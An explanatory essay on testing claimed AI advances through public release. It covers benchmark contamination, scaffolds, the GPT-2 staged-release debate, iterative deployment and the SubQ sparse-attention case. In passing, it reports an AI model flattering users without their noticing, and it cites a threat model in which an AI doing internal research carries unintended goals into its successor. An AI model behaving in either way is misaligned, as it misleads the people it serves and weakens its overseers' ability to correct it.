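# Testing Claimed AI Advances by Releasing Models to the Public

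## Kinds of claim and kinds of release

AI developers usually introduce a new model by claiming that it scores higher than its rivals on some test, that a new internal design has made it better, or that it does the same work for less money. Most of these claims concern language models, programs that produce text and computer code after training on very large amounts of both. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The model's architecture, or internal design, determines how those numbers combine, including how information from early in a text reaches the later parts.

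Outsiders can check a claimed AI advance only with what the developer gives them. The developer may publish a video or a chart, let a few chosen people test a private model, or offer a working system that anyone can use after signing up or downloading it. This last option is called public release. It is appealing as a check because thousands of strangers will try the model on problems the developer never thought of. How much they can establish depends on which claim they are checking and what they have received.

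### Score, cause, efficiency and usefulness

Announcements often combine four claims: that the model gets a certain score on a test, that a particular design produced the gain, that the model reaches the same quality with less computation, and that people get more done with it. The second is an architecture claim and needs quite different evidence from the other three, which are capability claims.

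The score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. The model receives a bug report and has to change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. Because the projects are public, a model may have seen the answers during training, a problem called contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that every leading model the company probed, its own included, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. The usual remedy is a held-out test set, whose questions the testers keep from developers. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists five of the nine benchmarks in the firm's current index as private, and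 these carry 60% of the weight. A benchmark can also be faulty. OpenAI at first recommended a successor called SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

A score also depends on things outside the model, such as the scaffold, which is the software that supplies the model's instructions and tools and manages the record of its work (some researchers call it a harness). According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching the scaffold changes the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found smaller differences. They ran seven models in three scaffolds, then repeated runs with nothing changed to measure random variation. On their larger set of tasks, eight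 of twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points, though elsewhere in the study one pairing of model and scaffold produced a gap of 14. They also cite earlier work in which scores from ten identical reruns varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scaffolds can matter more under tight constraints. When Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model very little room for its working record, a better way of trimming that record raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. Most good scaffolds probably perform about equally well in ordinary conditions, but nobody can assume this for a particular model.

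The other outside factor is test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer rather than to train. A developer can often raise a score by letting the model reason for longer or try several times. Compute use can also grow without raising the score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found that pass rates differed by at most 8 points, while the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task differed about fortyfold.

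The standard tool for testing an architecture claim is ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component to measure how much it contributed. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticized researchers for too often proposing many tweaks at once without ablations, when sometimes a single tweak accounts for the whole gain. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that public reports on new models rarely document which design ideas succeeded and which the developers abandoned.

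Comparing architectures properly is expensive. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch to compare a handful of designs, adjusting the training settings for every model, including the older baseline designs. Each run at the largest size, 8 billion parameters (weights), cost roughly $100,000. Cheaper runs are a poor substitute, because most differences between architectures nearly disappeared in carefully tuned models with 1.3 billion parameters and a tenth or less of the training text.

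Efficiency claims have a similar weakness in their baselines. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, and inventors of new ones had advertised speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over the standard choice, AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retested ten of them against an AdamW tuned with equal care. The largest speedup was 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters and only about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. In one widely copied recipe, changing a single setting made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those advertised for the new optimizers.

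Anyone who claims that a model is efficient must also specify the measure used. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues showed in *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) that parameter count, number of arithmetic operations and speed can rank the same models in different orders. A model that reuses one set of weights in every layer has few parameters, yet it performs as many operations as a model of the same shape with separate weights for each layer. Rankings can also differ between the resources needed to train models and those needed to answer queries.

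Benchmark scores are weakest as evidence for claims that a model is useful. The evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code changes written by AI, without telling them who or what had written each one. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. They also accepted only 68% of human-written changes that had been merged years before. After correcting for that, METR put the acceptance rate about 24 percentage points below the automated score. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what they can do. The gap is still a good reason not to assume that a model that solves 60% of the benchmark will solve 60%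 of a user's bugs. Preference votes, in which users pick the better of two anonymous answers, measure what people like, which differs from both usefulness and benchmark performance.

### Demonstration and test

A demonstration shows that something happened at least once, whereas a test can also produce evidence against the claim. If a model succeeds at a task one time in five, a developer who tries ten times has an 89% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Viewers of that recording cannot tell this model from one that succeeds every time. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, makes the same point about image generators that outsiders cannot use, where the developer can choose to publish only pictures of animals, for example, or of people in silhouette.

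A demonstration becomes a test only if someone fixes the tasks, the number of attempts and the marking in advance, and then counts the failures. A developer can do this honestly in private, but outsiders see only the runs it chooses to report. If the claim is only that a model can do something, one successful demonstration is enough, provided that others can check the result and rule out human help.

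### The ladder of access

Solaiman describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Five steps matter most for checking claims: a demonstration, a private beta, an API, open weights, and code with the training recipe. Developers may move through these steps gradually with one system (staged release), or release a series of systems early and learn from each (iterative deployment).

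A private beta gives access to a small group chosen by the developer. Real testing starts at this stage, because the group's members can bring their own tasks and count failures. They often have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But invited testers sometimes get deeper access than the public ever will, such as a version of the model without refusals or a view of its raw reasoning.

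With API access, people use the model through the developer's servers without seeing its weights or code. When this is open to all, anyone can rerun the published benchmark, write new questions that cannot have been in the training data, and record price and speed. These tests measure the whole service rather than the model alone. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that an interface can hide filters layered on top of the model, which distort impressions of its performance. Charnock and colleagues add that safeguards can mask a model's real capabilities, and that query limits may leave testers with too few runs for a firm result.

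Open weights are trained parameters that others can download and run. Testers get a copy that the developer cannot quietly change, and they can inspect the architecture, switch parts of it off, and measure memory and speed on their own machines. A comparison can still go wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a speed comparison between two models that ran on different versions of the serving software, so nobody could attribute the difference to the architecture. Not everyone who can download a model can afford to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculate that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needs at least eight data-centre processors, which cost about $200,000 in total, excluding servers. Most people therefore rent an open model from a hosting company, and Epoch AI found that the same model scores differently from one host to another, partly because some hosts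 cut answers short.

A model's weights do not show how the developer made it. To learn that, outsiders need the training code, the settings and preferably the data, so that they can retrain the model with one thing changed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes stronger access as coming closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch. Outsiders with less money can run the comparison on small models. Wang and colleagues propose training the new design and its baseline on the same data at five budgets, each about three times the one before, to see whether the advantage holds as the models grow.

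| What outsiders receive | Score | Cause (architecture claim) | Efficiency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One success, chosen by the developer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Private beta | Invited testers can rerun the benchmark | Comparison of finished systems only | Speed and price under trial conditions | Trials with a few selected users |
| API open to all | Anyone can rerun it and add fresh questions | Comparison of finished systems only | Speed, price and tokens per task | Trials in ordinary work |
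| Open weights | The same, on a fixed copy without outside filters | Whether the component exists, and what happens without it in the finished model | Memory, operations and speed on the tester's own machines | The same, plus versions adapted to a user's needs |
| Code with training recipe | The same, plus a search for test questions in the training data, if that is public | Retraining with and without the component | Training cost against an equally tuned baseline | The same as with open weights |

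### An invented announcement

Suppose a firm announces that a new memory design raised its model's score on a coding benchmark from 60% to 75%. The firm is claiming that the model used to score 60%, that it now scores 75%, and that the memory design caused the 15-point gain. It has made no claim about efficiency or usefulness, although many readers will assume that both improved.

The firm first shows a video in which the model fixes a bug by recalling a detail from much earlier in a long file. The video doesn't test any of the claims in the sentence. Next, the firm runs a private beta, and the testers rerun the benchmark and also get 75%. This gives the new score some support, though the firm chose the testers.

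Then the API opens to everyone. If the old model is still available, outsiders can run it in the new scaffold with the same test-time compute. If it now scores 71%, eleven of the fifteen points came from the change of conditions, and the remaining four could be variation between identical runs. Outsiders can also write new questions of equal difficulty. If the old model stays near 60% on these and the new one drops to 61%, contamination is the likely explanation.

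The size of the benchmark also matters. If it has 200 questions and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.75 × 0.25/200), or about 4.6 points. The 95% interval for the gain then runs from roughly 6 to 24 points. With 45 questions, it runs from about −4 to 34 points, so there may have been no gain.

Nobody outside the firm has examined the memory design yet. Once the firm releases the weights, testers can confirm that the design exists and see how the model scores with it switched off. Even if the score fell from 75% to 30%, that wouldn't prove the design caused the high score, because the rest of the model learned to work with that component in place. A model trained without it from the start might also have reached 75%. Outsiders need the training recipe to build that second model with the same data and equally careful tuning.

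Allen-Zhu's experiments include a case much like this one. Most language models are Transformers, which look back over all the earlier text for each new token. Linear models instead keep a running memory of fixed size, which reduces the computation needed for long texts. One linear design, Gated DeltaNet, adds a rule for correcting what the memory already holds, and at every size tested it beat a simpler design that only accumulates. Allen-Zhu then gave both designs a small extra layer that mixes each token with the three before it, and the gap between them shrank to within 0.3 points. The correction rule had probably helped mostly by mixing neighbouring words indirectly, rather than by improving the memory. The same linear models matched or beat Transformers on standard benchmarks but could not reliably recover a birth year from a few short statements scattered among 500 unrelated tokens.

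## The arguments over release since GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It set records on several language benchmarks and could continue a short prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, flood social media with abuse, or produce spam and phishing messages. The lab published a paper, the code for generating text and a model about a twelfth of the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. Axios's *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described this as the first known time a major research group had cited safety as its reason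 for keeping AI work secret.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, and mainly wanted to give people time to discuss the consequences first.

### GPT-2's critics and the nine months

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that a few journalists had tried the full model while academic researchers had not. The resulting coverage included a headline about bracing for the robot apocalypse, and outsiders had no good way to tell how advanced or dangerous the model was. Language researchers normally published their trained models, and Google had released one, BERT, in full less than six months earlier. EFF worried that if large private labs took OpenAI's decision as permission to stop, the field might turn into an arms race between corporations.

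In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, an editor of The Gradient, gave more specific reasons why GPT-2's results were hard to check. OpenAI admitted that it had hand-picked its sample texts, and Zhang pointed out that it had picked the prompts too. Nonsense is harder to spot in a text that follows a prompt about English-speaking unicorns. The BERT paper had used ablations to show that its design helped independently of the model's size, and OpenAI had published nothing comparable. Zhang believed the results anyway, because of OpenAI's record of open work, but warned that less honest labs would exploit a habit of taking results on trust. Zhang had also linked to the wrong page of unselected outputs and, after one of GPT-2's developers pointed this out, added a correction saying that the raw samples were much closer to the selected ones. Because OpenAI had published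 those raw samples, readers could at least check how much the selection flattered the model.

OpenAI released the larger versions in steps, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that four outside research groups studied the model during this time, while OpenAI staff watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. The staff found some talk of misuse, which they attributed to media coverage of the February announcement. The people discussing misuse showed little technical skill.

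In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University released a model the size of the largest GPT-2 before OpenAI released its own. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train. Neither student had worked on language modelling before, and they had to guess how OpenAI had filtered its data, but on most test sets their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI said GPT-2 did. The same month, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The replications made withholding the model less effective, but they were also good evidence for OpenAI's original claim. In one respect they were better evidence than a download of GPT-2 would have been, because they showed that other people could make the published method work.

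OpenAI published its findings when it released the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model to 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest, and the small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned the model, training it further on specialised text, until it wrote propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the lab had said in August that a practical detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI had seen no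 strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not see every threat.

That last finding is equally consistent with staged release having worked and with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous, and nobody could rerun the year without the delay to check. People whom MIT Technology Review interviewed that August were divided on the staged release. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research consortium, called it a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for staging to achieve much, but valued the precedent.

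### Release as a way to find the truth

People still make most of the arguments from 2019. Some are about whether a developer's claims are true, and others are about safety or commercial advantage.

One argument for release is that outsiders need to check developers' claims, because developers gain by overstating their results and outsiders with no stake will test more honestly. Outsiders can test only what they can use, so they need access to the system, but a developer can give them that without opening it to everyone. EFF's own minimum demand was that academic researchers get the full model.

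The best argument for public release over testing by invitation is that a developer who picks the testers can pick friendly ones, and testers who hope for another invitation have a reason to be polite. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after publishing unflattering outputs. GPT-2 had no such board, and OpenAI negotiated with each partner itself. Public release has an advantage when no neutral body chooses the testers, but even an API open to everyone cannot settle a claim about a model's architecture.

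Public use also reveals problems that nobody thought to test for. In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had prepared for misleading political content from GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2, and for malware from its coding model Codex. It then had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and with users who role-played racist fantasies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the general argument in a November 2025 interview with the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, saying that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became so reliable mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them.

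Learning from failures in public use works for AI only if people can notice the failures and repair the damage. A plane crash is obvious, but users may not notice that a model is flattering them, and may even like it, which was part of the trouble with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Airliners also have to pass certification before they carry passengers. Developers can sometimes find unexpected failures without involving the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. The chance to learn from failures is a good reason to try a model in real use before trusting its test scores, but a weaker reason to start with millions of users.

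### Release as preparation

Other arguments support release as a way to prepare society, even when nobody doubts the developer's claims. Zhang used Photoshop as an example. Stalin could deceive people by erasing executed rivals from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. Today everybody knows, so altered pictures do less harm. If people resist deception once they know what a technology can do, and learn this best when it is widely available, then developers should release it. Zhang limited the argument to technologies that deceive. Public awareness is no reason to release a model that helps people engineer a virus, because knowing about the virus doesn't protect anyone from infection.

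A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, rejected the comparison, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Another difficulty is that GPT-2 became famous while OpenAI was withholding it. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, observed that most people had ignored warnings about such models until OpenAI showed one working. So a demonstration can get people's attention, but to judge by the robot apocalypse headline, it is less good at informing them. Howard thought that tools remain "abstract and mysterious" to people who cannot use them. Public release probably does more to correct impressions of AI than to create them.

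The argument about sudden jumps is that developers keep improving their models whether or not they release them. Regular releases therefore replace one large change with several small ones, which people, businesses and governments adapt to better. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. In February 2023 it wrote that releasing successively stronger systems would give people time to understand them and pass regulations while the stakes were still fairly low, and would reduce the number of situations in which society has only one chance to get things right.

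Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) tied the policy to a view of how AI would progress. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans, to arrive in a single leap. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, and concluded that the best way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

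The main question is therefore how much changes between releases. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told *Fortune* that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, and that OpenAI's future systems might differ a good deal from their predecessors (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). In its own post, OpenAI conceded that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Frequent releases also do not guarantee small changes. A company that doubles its speed of development can release twice as often with changes just as large, which gives society half as long to adjust to each.

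The post also attributed GPT-2's staged release to an earlier period when OpenAI expected a leap and treated weak models with "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan that release and later led policy research at OpenAI, disputed this. He said the release was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and was not based on expecting a leap. He was more worried that the post seemed to put the burden of proof on people with concerns, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop a release. Iterative deployment can evidently mean either careful small steps or a presumption in favour of shipping. It also suits a company that sells access to its models, so following the policy is not in itself evidence of caution.

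Sutskever has moved towards part of this argument. He co-founded OpenAI, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, without selling weaker products along the way. When Patel asked whether this was still the plan, Sutskever answered, "Maybe." He liked being insulated from the "rat race" of the market, which forces difficult trade-offs on companies. But he said he might change the plan if superintelligence proved to be far off, and he also saw value in letting people see what the most powerful AI can do by putting it into the world. Later in the interview he said, "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance." He hedged about whether this would alter SSI's plans. He added that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the question was what to release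 first.

He had changed his emphasis but did not commit to releasing anything by a given date. His reason was that he thought most people, including most who work on AI, cannot picture systems much stronger than today's until someone shows them one. He said that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and anyone else that its research was right, but he declined to discuss some of his main ideas in detail, so nobody listening to the interview could have checked them.

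### Reasons to wait

The main reason for waiting is still the one OpenAI gave in 2019. Some people will use a capable model to do harm, safeguards will not stop all of them, and a delay gives everyone else time to prepare. A delay helps only if attackers cannot easily get the same capability elsewhere and defenders can do something useful in the meantime. GPT-2 met neither condition well. Howard estimated that training a copy in a month would take 80 graphics processors and cost between $50,000 and $100,000. A government trying to swing a foreign election can easily afford that, but a small group trying to detect fake text may not be able to. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for recognising their own output.

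According to *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, AI researchers in the GPT-2 debate relied on ideas from computer security. OpenAI, for instance, called its approach "responsible disclosure", which in security means telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing it once the maker has had time to fix it. EFF replied that no company could issue a fix for people's willingness to believe fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. The analogy fits better when a model is good at finding software flaws, since defenders with early access can find and repair them first. Anthropic tried something like this in 2026, when it gave selected outsiders access to Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public.

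Releasing a model's weights is riskier than offering an API because nobody can recall them. A company can shut down an API overnight, but it cannot delete a file that thousands of people have copied, and anyone who has the file can retrain the model, as the Middlebury researchers did. A developer that waits can still release later. This is a strong argument for waiting when the worst outcome is severe and further testing would help predict it. It is a weak argument against offering an API, and it assumes that the developer can keep the weights secret. Solaiman cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI offered as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days. Permanence does help with checking claims, because testers keep a fixed copy.

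Release can also speed up rivals, who can use the model in their own research or train new models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. OpenAI's 2023 statement listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the dangers that might one day lead the company to change its deployment plans. But much of the pressure comes from the announcement alone. Howard argued that the hard part of developing a technology is generally showing that a problem can be solved at all. Sutskever similarly expected that a successful product would show competitors that "something different is possible" without revealing its method. A developer that announces a breakthrough but keeps the model private therefore still gives rivals a reason to hurry, and nobody outside can check whether the breakthrough is real. Anyone who favours withholding a model to avoid a race should also oppose announcing it. Companies also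 have a commercial reason to favour the argument for withholding models, since secrecy protects their lead.

The case for protecting users depends on whether the developer's claims are true. If a company releases a system before anyone has validated it, customers suffer from its errors, often without knowing that they are part of the test. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the company, called it an excuse for releasing products without first making sure in isolation that they were safe.

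Supporters of early release can argue that users are free to try a new system on something unimportant and compare it with what they already have. This is reasonable for a programmer, who can run the code and see whether it works, but a patient who gets a confident but wrong answer about a drug dose may have no way to notice the error. Early release is easier to defend when users can readily spot mistakes. Otherwise, developers should validate their claims first.

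### Delay while development continues

A company that delays releasing a model can still use it internally, and the 2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delay on this basis. It describes a cycle in which a company first uses a new AI for its own research, including research on AI, then builds a stronger successor with that AI's help, and then decides whether the successor is safe to release. If the AI doing the research has goals that its makers did not intend, it may pass them on to the successor, and a safety check just before public release may come too late. Delaying only the release does not address this risk from internal use. It also widens the gap between the AI that insiders use and the AI that everyone else has seen, which leaves society less prepared and concentrates power in the company.

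The author argues that the effect of delaying release on misuse depends on the period and the type of threat. Delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably makes people safer in the near term. Over roughly the next one to five years, the effect is unclear, because public use teaches people about the risks and gives more defenders access to good models. In the longer term, delay is probably harmful. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders. The author recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

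The essay presents these views tentatively, and suggests that the boost release gives to other companies' AI research is plausibly its biggest drawback. Release may also close the gap only temporarily, because the company's internal models may pull ahead again if it spends the extra revenue on faster development. The essay's case also depends on the public and governments making good use of what they learn, and it offers little evidence that they would. It still seems right in its central point that withholding a model from the public doesn't necessarily mean a company has slowed down. Releasing everything promptly looks no easier, since *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that some of the developers' own staff consider unreleased models too unsafe to release.

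One compromise is to give access to selected outsiders, but the author guesses that this loses most of the benefits of public release. That is plausible for public awareness, but much less so for checking a developer's claims. A few independent testers with enough time, deep access and the freedom to publish can answer questions about a benchmark score that most users would never think to ask.

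## SubQ: a new architecture first tested in private, then sold openly

Subquadratic, a Miami startup, launched a private beta in May 2026. It said it had found a way around the main reason language models are slow and expensive on long texts. It paid a testing firm to check some of its figures, and in December it began selling a model to anyone who signed up. It has not published how the method works.

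### Why long texts cost so much

The expense comes from attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

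output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here q is the query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the number of entries in a key. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, because each token has on average n/2 others before it. In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues at Subquadratic count 8.6 billion comparisons per layer for 128,000 tokens and 549 billion for 1 million, so eight times as much text takes 64 times as many comparisons. The rest of the model handles each token separately, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length.

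This standard method is called dense attention. FlashAttention, the usual software for it, rearranges the calculation to use far less memory but makes just as many comparisons.

Sparse attention makes only some of these comparisons, and it is hard to choose which. A fixed rule, such as keeping the last few thousand tokens, takes little compute but misses a relevant sentence further back, which a rule based on content can find. But if the model scores every earlier token to decide which ones to keep, as in DeepSeek Sparse Attention, choosing takes n²/2 comparisons, even if each one takes little compute. Subquadratic says its method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA), chooses by content and that the compute needed for choosing also grows linearly.

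Based on the company's figures, each token appears to attend to a fixed number of others, about 8,000. In a text of 1 million tokens, the average token has about 500,000 before it, and the 64-fold reduction that the company reports would leave about 8,000. At 12 million tokens, the average is 6 million, and Ramirez and colleagues report that SSA attends to 0.13% of them, also about 8,000. If so, the invention would be a way to find the right 8,000 without examining the rest. Ramirez and colleagues write only that the mechanism for this is "outside the scope of this report".

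### The launch in May

Subquadratic launched on 5 May 2026 with $29 million in funding and a model called SubQ 1M-Preview. According to the technology blog NovaKnown, it offered an API, a coding tool and a search tool in private beta. The company said its design cut attention compute almost 1,000-fold at 12 million tokens. Its later figures imply a somewhat smaller reduction. They give a 64.5-fold reduction at 1 million tokens, which becomes about 770-fold at 12 million if SubQ's compute grows linearly and standard attention's grows quadratically.

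Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026), published the same day, promised a full model card later. VentureBeat's headline for *Miami startup Subquadratic claims 1,000x AI efficiency gain with SubQ model* (2026) also said that researchers were demanding independent proof. In June, The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* quoted an AI engineer who had written that SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the Transformer or "AI Theranos", a reference to the blood-testing company whose technology did not work. By then, tens of thousands of people had joined the waiting list, but only a handful had access.

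### What Appen measured

The first detailed outside test came six days after the launch, from Appen, a company that evaluates AI models and supplies data for training them. In *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*, Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026) timed SSA against FlashAttention-2 on an Nvidia B200 processor at four text lengths. From 128,000 to 1 million tokens, an eightfold increase, the time for FlashAttention-2 rose 66.55-fold and the time for SSA 7.95-fold, close to the 64-fold rise expected from quadratic growth and the 8-fold rise expected from linear growth. At 1 million tokens, SSA took 381 milliseconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4 seconds, 56 times as long. Subquadratic's own report gives the same ratio for a single layer on an older processor, the H100, with times of 966 and 54,164 milliseconds.

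These timings are the best public evidence that SSA's computation grows almost linearly with the length of the text. The 56-fold speed advantage is harder to apply to ordinary use because it also depends on that length. Appen's growth figures imply an advantage of about 6.7 times at 128,000 tokens, and the company found none near 16,000. SSA saves nothing outside the attention layers. The advantage also depends on the baseline, FlashAttention-2, which dates from 2023. FlashAttention-3, a later version written for the H100, runs up to about twice as fast on that chip.

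It is also unclear how much computation SSA needs to choose tokens. When Ramirez and colleagues compare SSA with DeepSeek's method, their operation counts for SSA equal the operations needed to attend to the chosen tokens alone, at every length from 128,000 to 12 million. Either choosing the tokens takes almost no computation or the company left it out of the counts. Appen described its timings as end-to-end, so they should include this step, but its summary does not list the operations it timed.

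Appen's second test appeared on 16 June, the same day as the company's technical report. In *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval*, Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026) reported that the new model scored 89.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Appen gave the model four attempts at each of 1,055 problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The average success rate for a single attempt could be between 43% and 89.7%, depending on how the successes were spread across the problems. (If every problem were equally hard, a rate of 43% would give 1 − 0.57⁴, or about 89%.) The company also used the four-attempt measure for rival models, and SubQ came close to GPT-5.5 (92%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (92.2%).

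The other main result came from a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model has to find one planted statement in a very long text. Appen asked 50 questions at each length and reported scores of 100% at 1 and 2 million tokens and 98% at 6 and 12 million. With so few questions, a score of 98% is compatible with a true rate from about 89% to almost 100%. The test is also easy for sparse attention, because the model only needs to select one distinctive statement. In a May test at only 128,000 tokens, an earlier model found single statements every time but scored 68% on the hardest task with several similar keys.

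Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) attributed all four needle scores to SubQ 1.1 Small and said that Appen had independently verified the benchmark results. Appen, however, attributed the scores at 6 and 12 million tokens to a "nano" variant. A reader of the announcement would conclude that one model both retrieved statements at 12 million tokens and wrote code at the level of the best systems, but Appen's summary does not support that. The nano variant's scores are no less impressive as evidence for SSA, and the task might even be harder for a smaller model.

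### How far to trust a commissioned test

Subquadratic hired Appen to do the testing. The main risk in this arrangement is that a client can influence which questions a tester asks and which answers become public. The payment is no reason to assume that Appen made up results, since companies pay their financial auditors too.

Appen does not state in its summaries who chose the benchmarks. SubQ's developer appears to have had considerable influence over the choice, because Ramirez and colleagues describe preparing the needle questions for third-party verification. The benchmarks also kept changing. The published coding score came from SWE-bench Verified in May (81.8%), LiveCodeBench in June and DeepSWE in December (66.4%), so readers cannot tell from these scores whether the models improved. There were good reasons to switch. SWE-bench Verified had a known contamination problem, and in June,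 a month after citing the SWE-bench score as proof of top performance, Appen wrote that tests of that kind were easier to game.

The company also stopped relying on MRCR, a retrieval test on which Appen had reported 86.2% in May. Ramirez and colleagues explain that versions of the model with higher MRCR scores often did worse on realistic work with code and contracts. The finding is believable and useful, but the evidence comes from internal spot-checks scored by the company's own staff.

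Appen's account of its access is confusing. In May it said that it had used only Subquadratic's API and login keys and had received no weights. But nobody can profile a single attention layer on a named processor through an ordinary API, so someone must have given Appen the layer's software or run it on Appen's behalf. A later version of Appen's page applies the statement about access only to the benchmarks. If the timing was done on a machine that Subquadratic had set up, the result would be less independent than Appen's signed attestation suggests.

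Appen also went beyond its evidence when it took the high coding score as a sign that sparse attention does not reduce quality on complex tasks. To show that, it would have needed to compare the model with a dense-attention version, which it did not test.

A second evaluator, LayerLens (2026), announced in May that it would put SubQ through the same tests as the more than 200 other models on its platform and publish the results. Subquadratic is a customer of LayerLens too, but a client has much less room to pick favourable tests when every model takes the same set.

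### The model underneath

The June report disclosed that Subquadratic had built SubQ from an existing open-weight model rather than training it from scratch. The company replaced the model's dense attention with SSA and trained the result on roughly a trillion more tokens of long text. Ramirez and colleagues call the original the "donor model" and do not name it.

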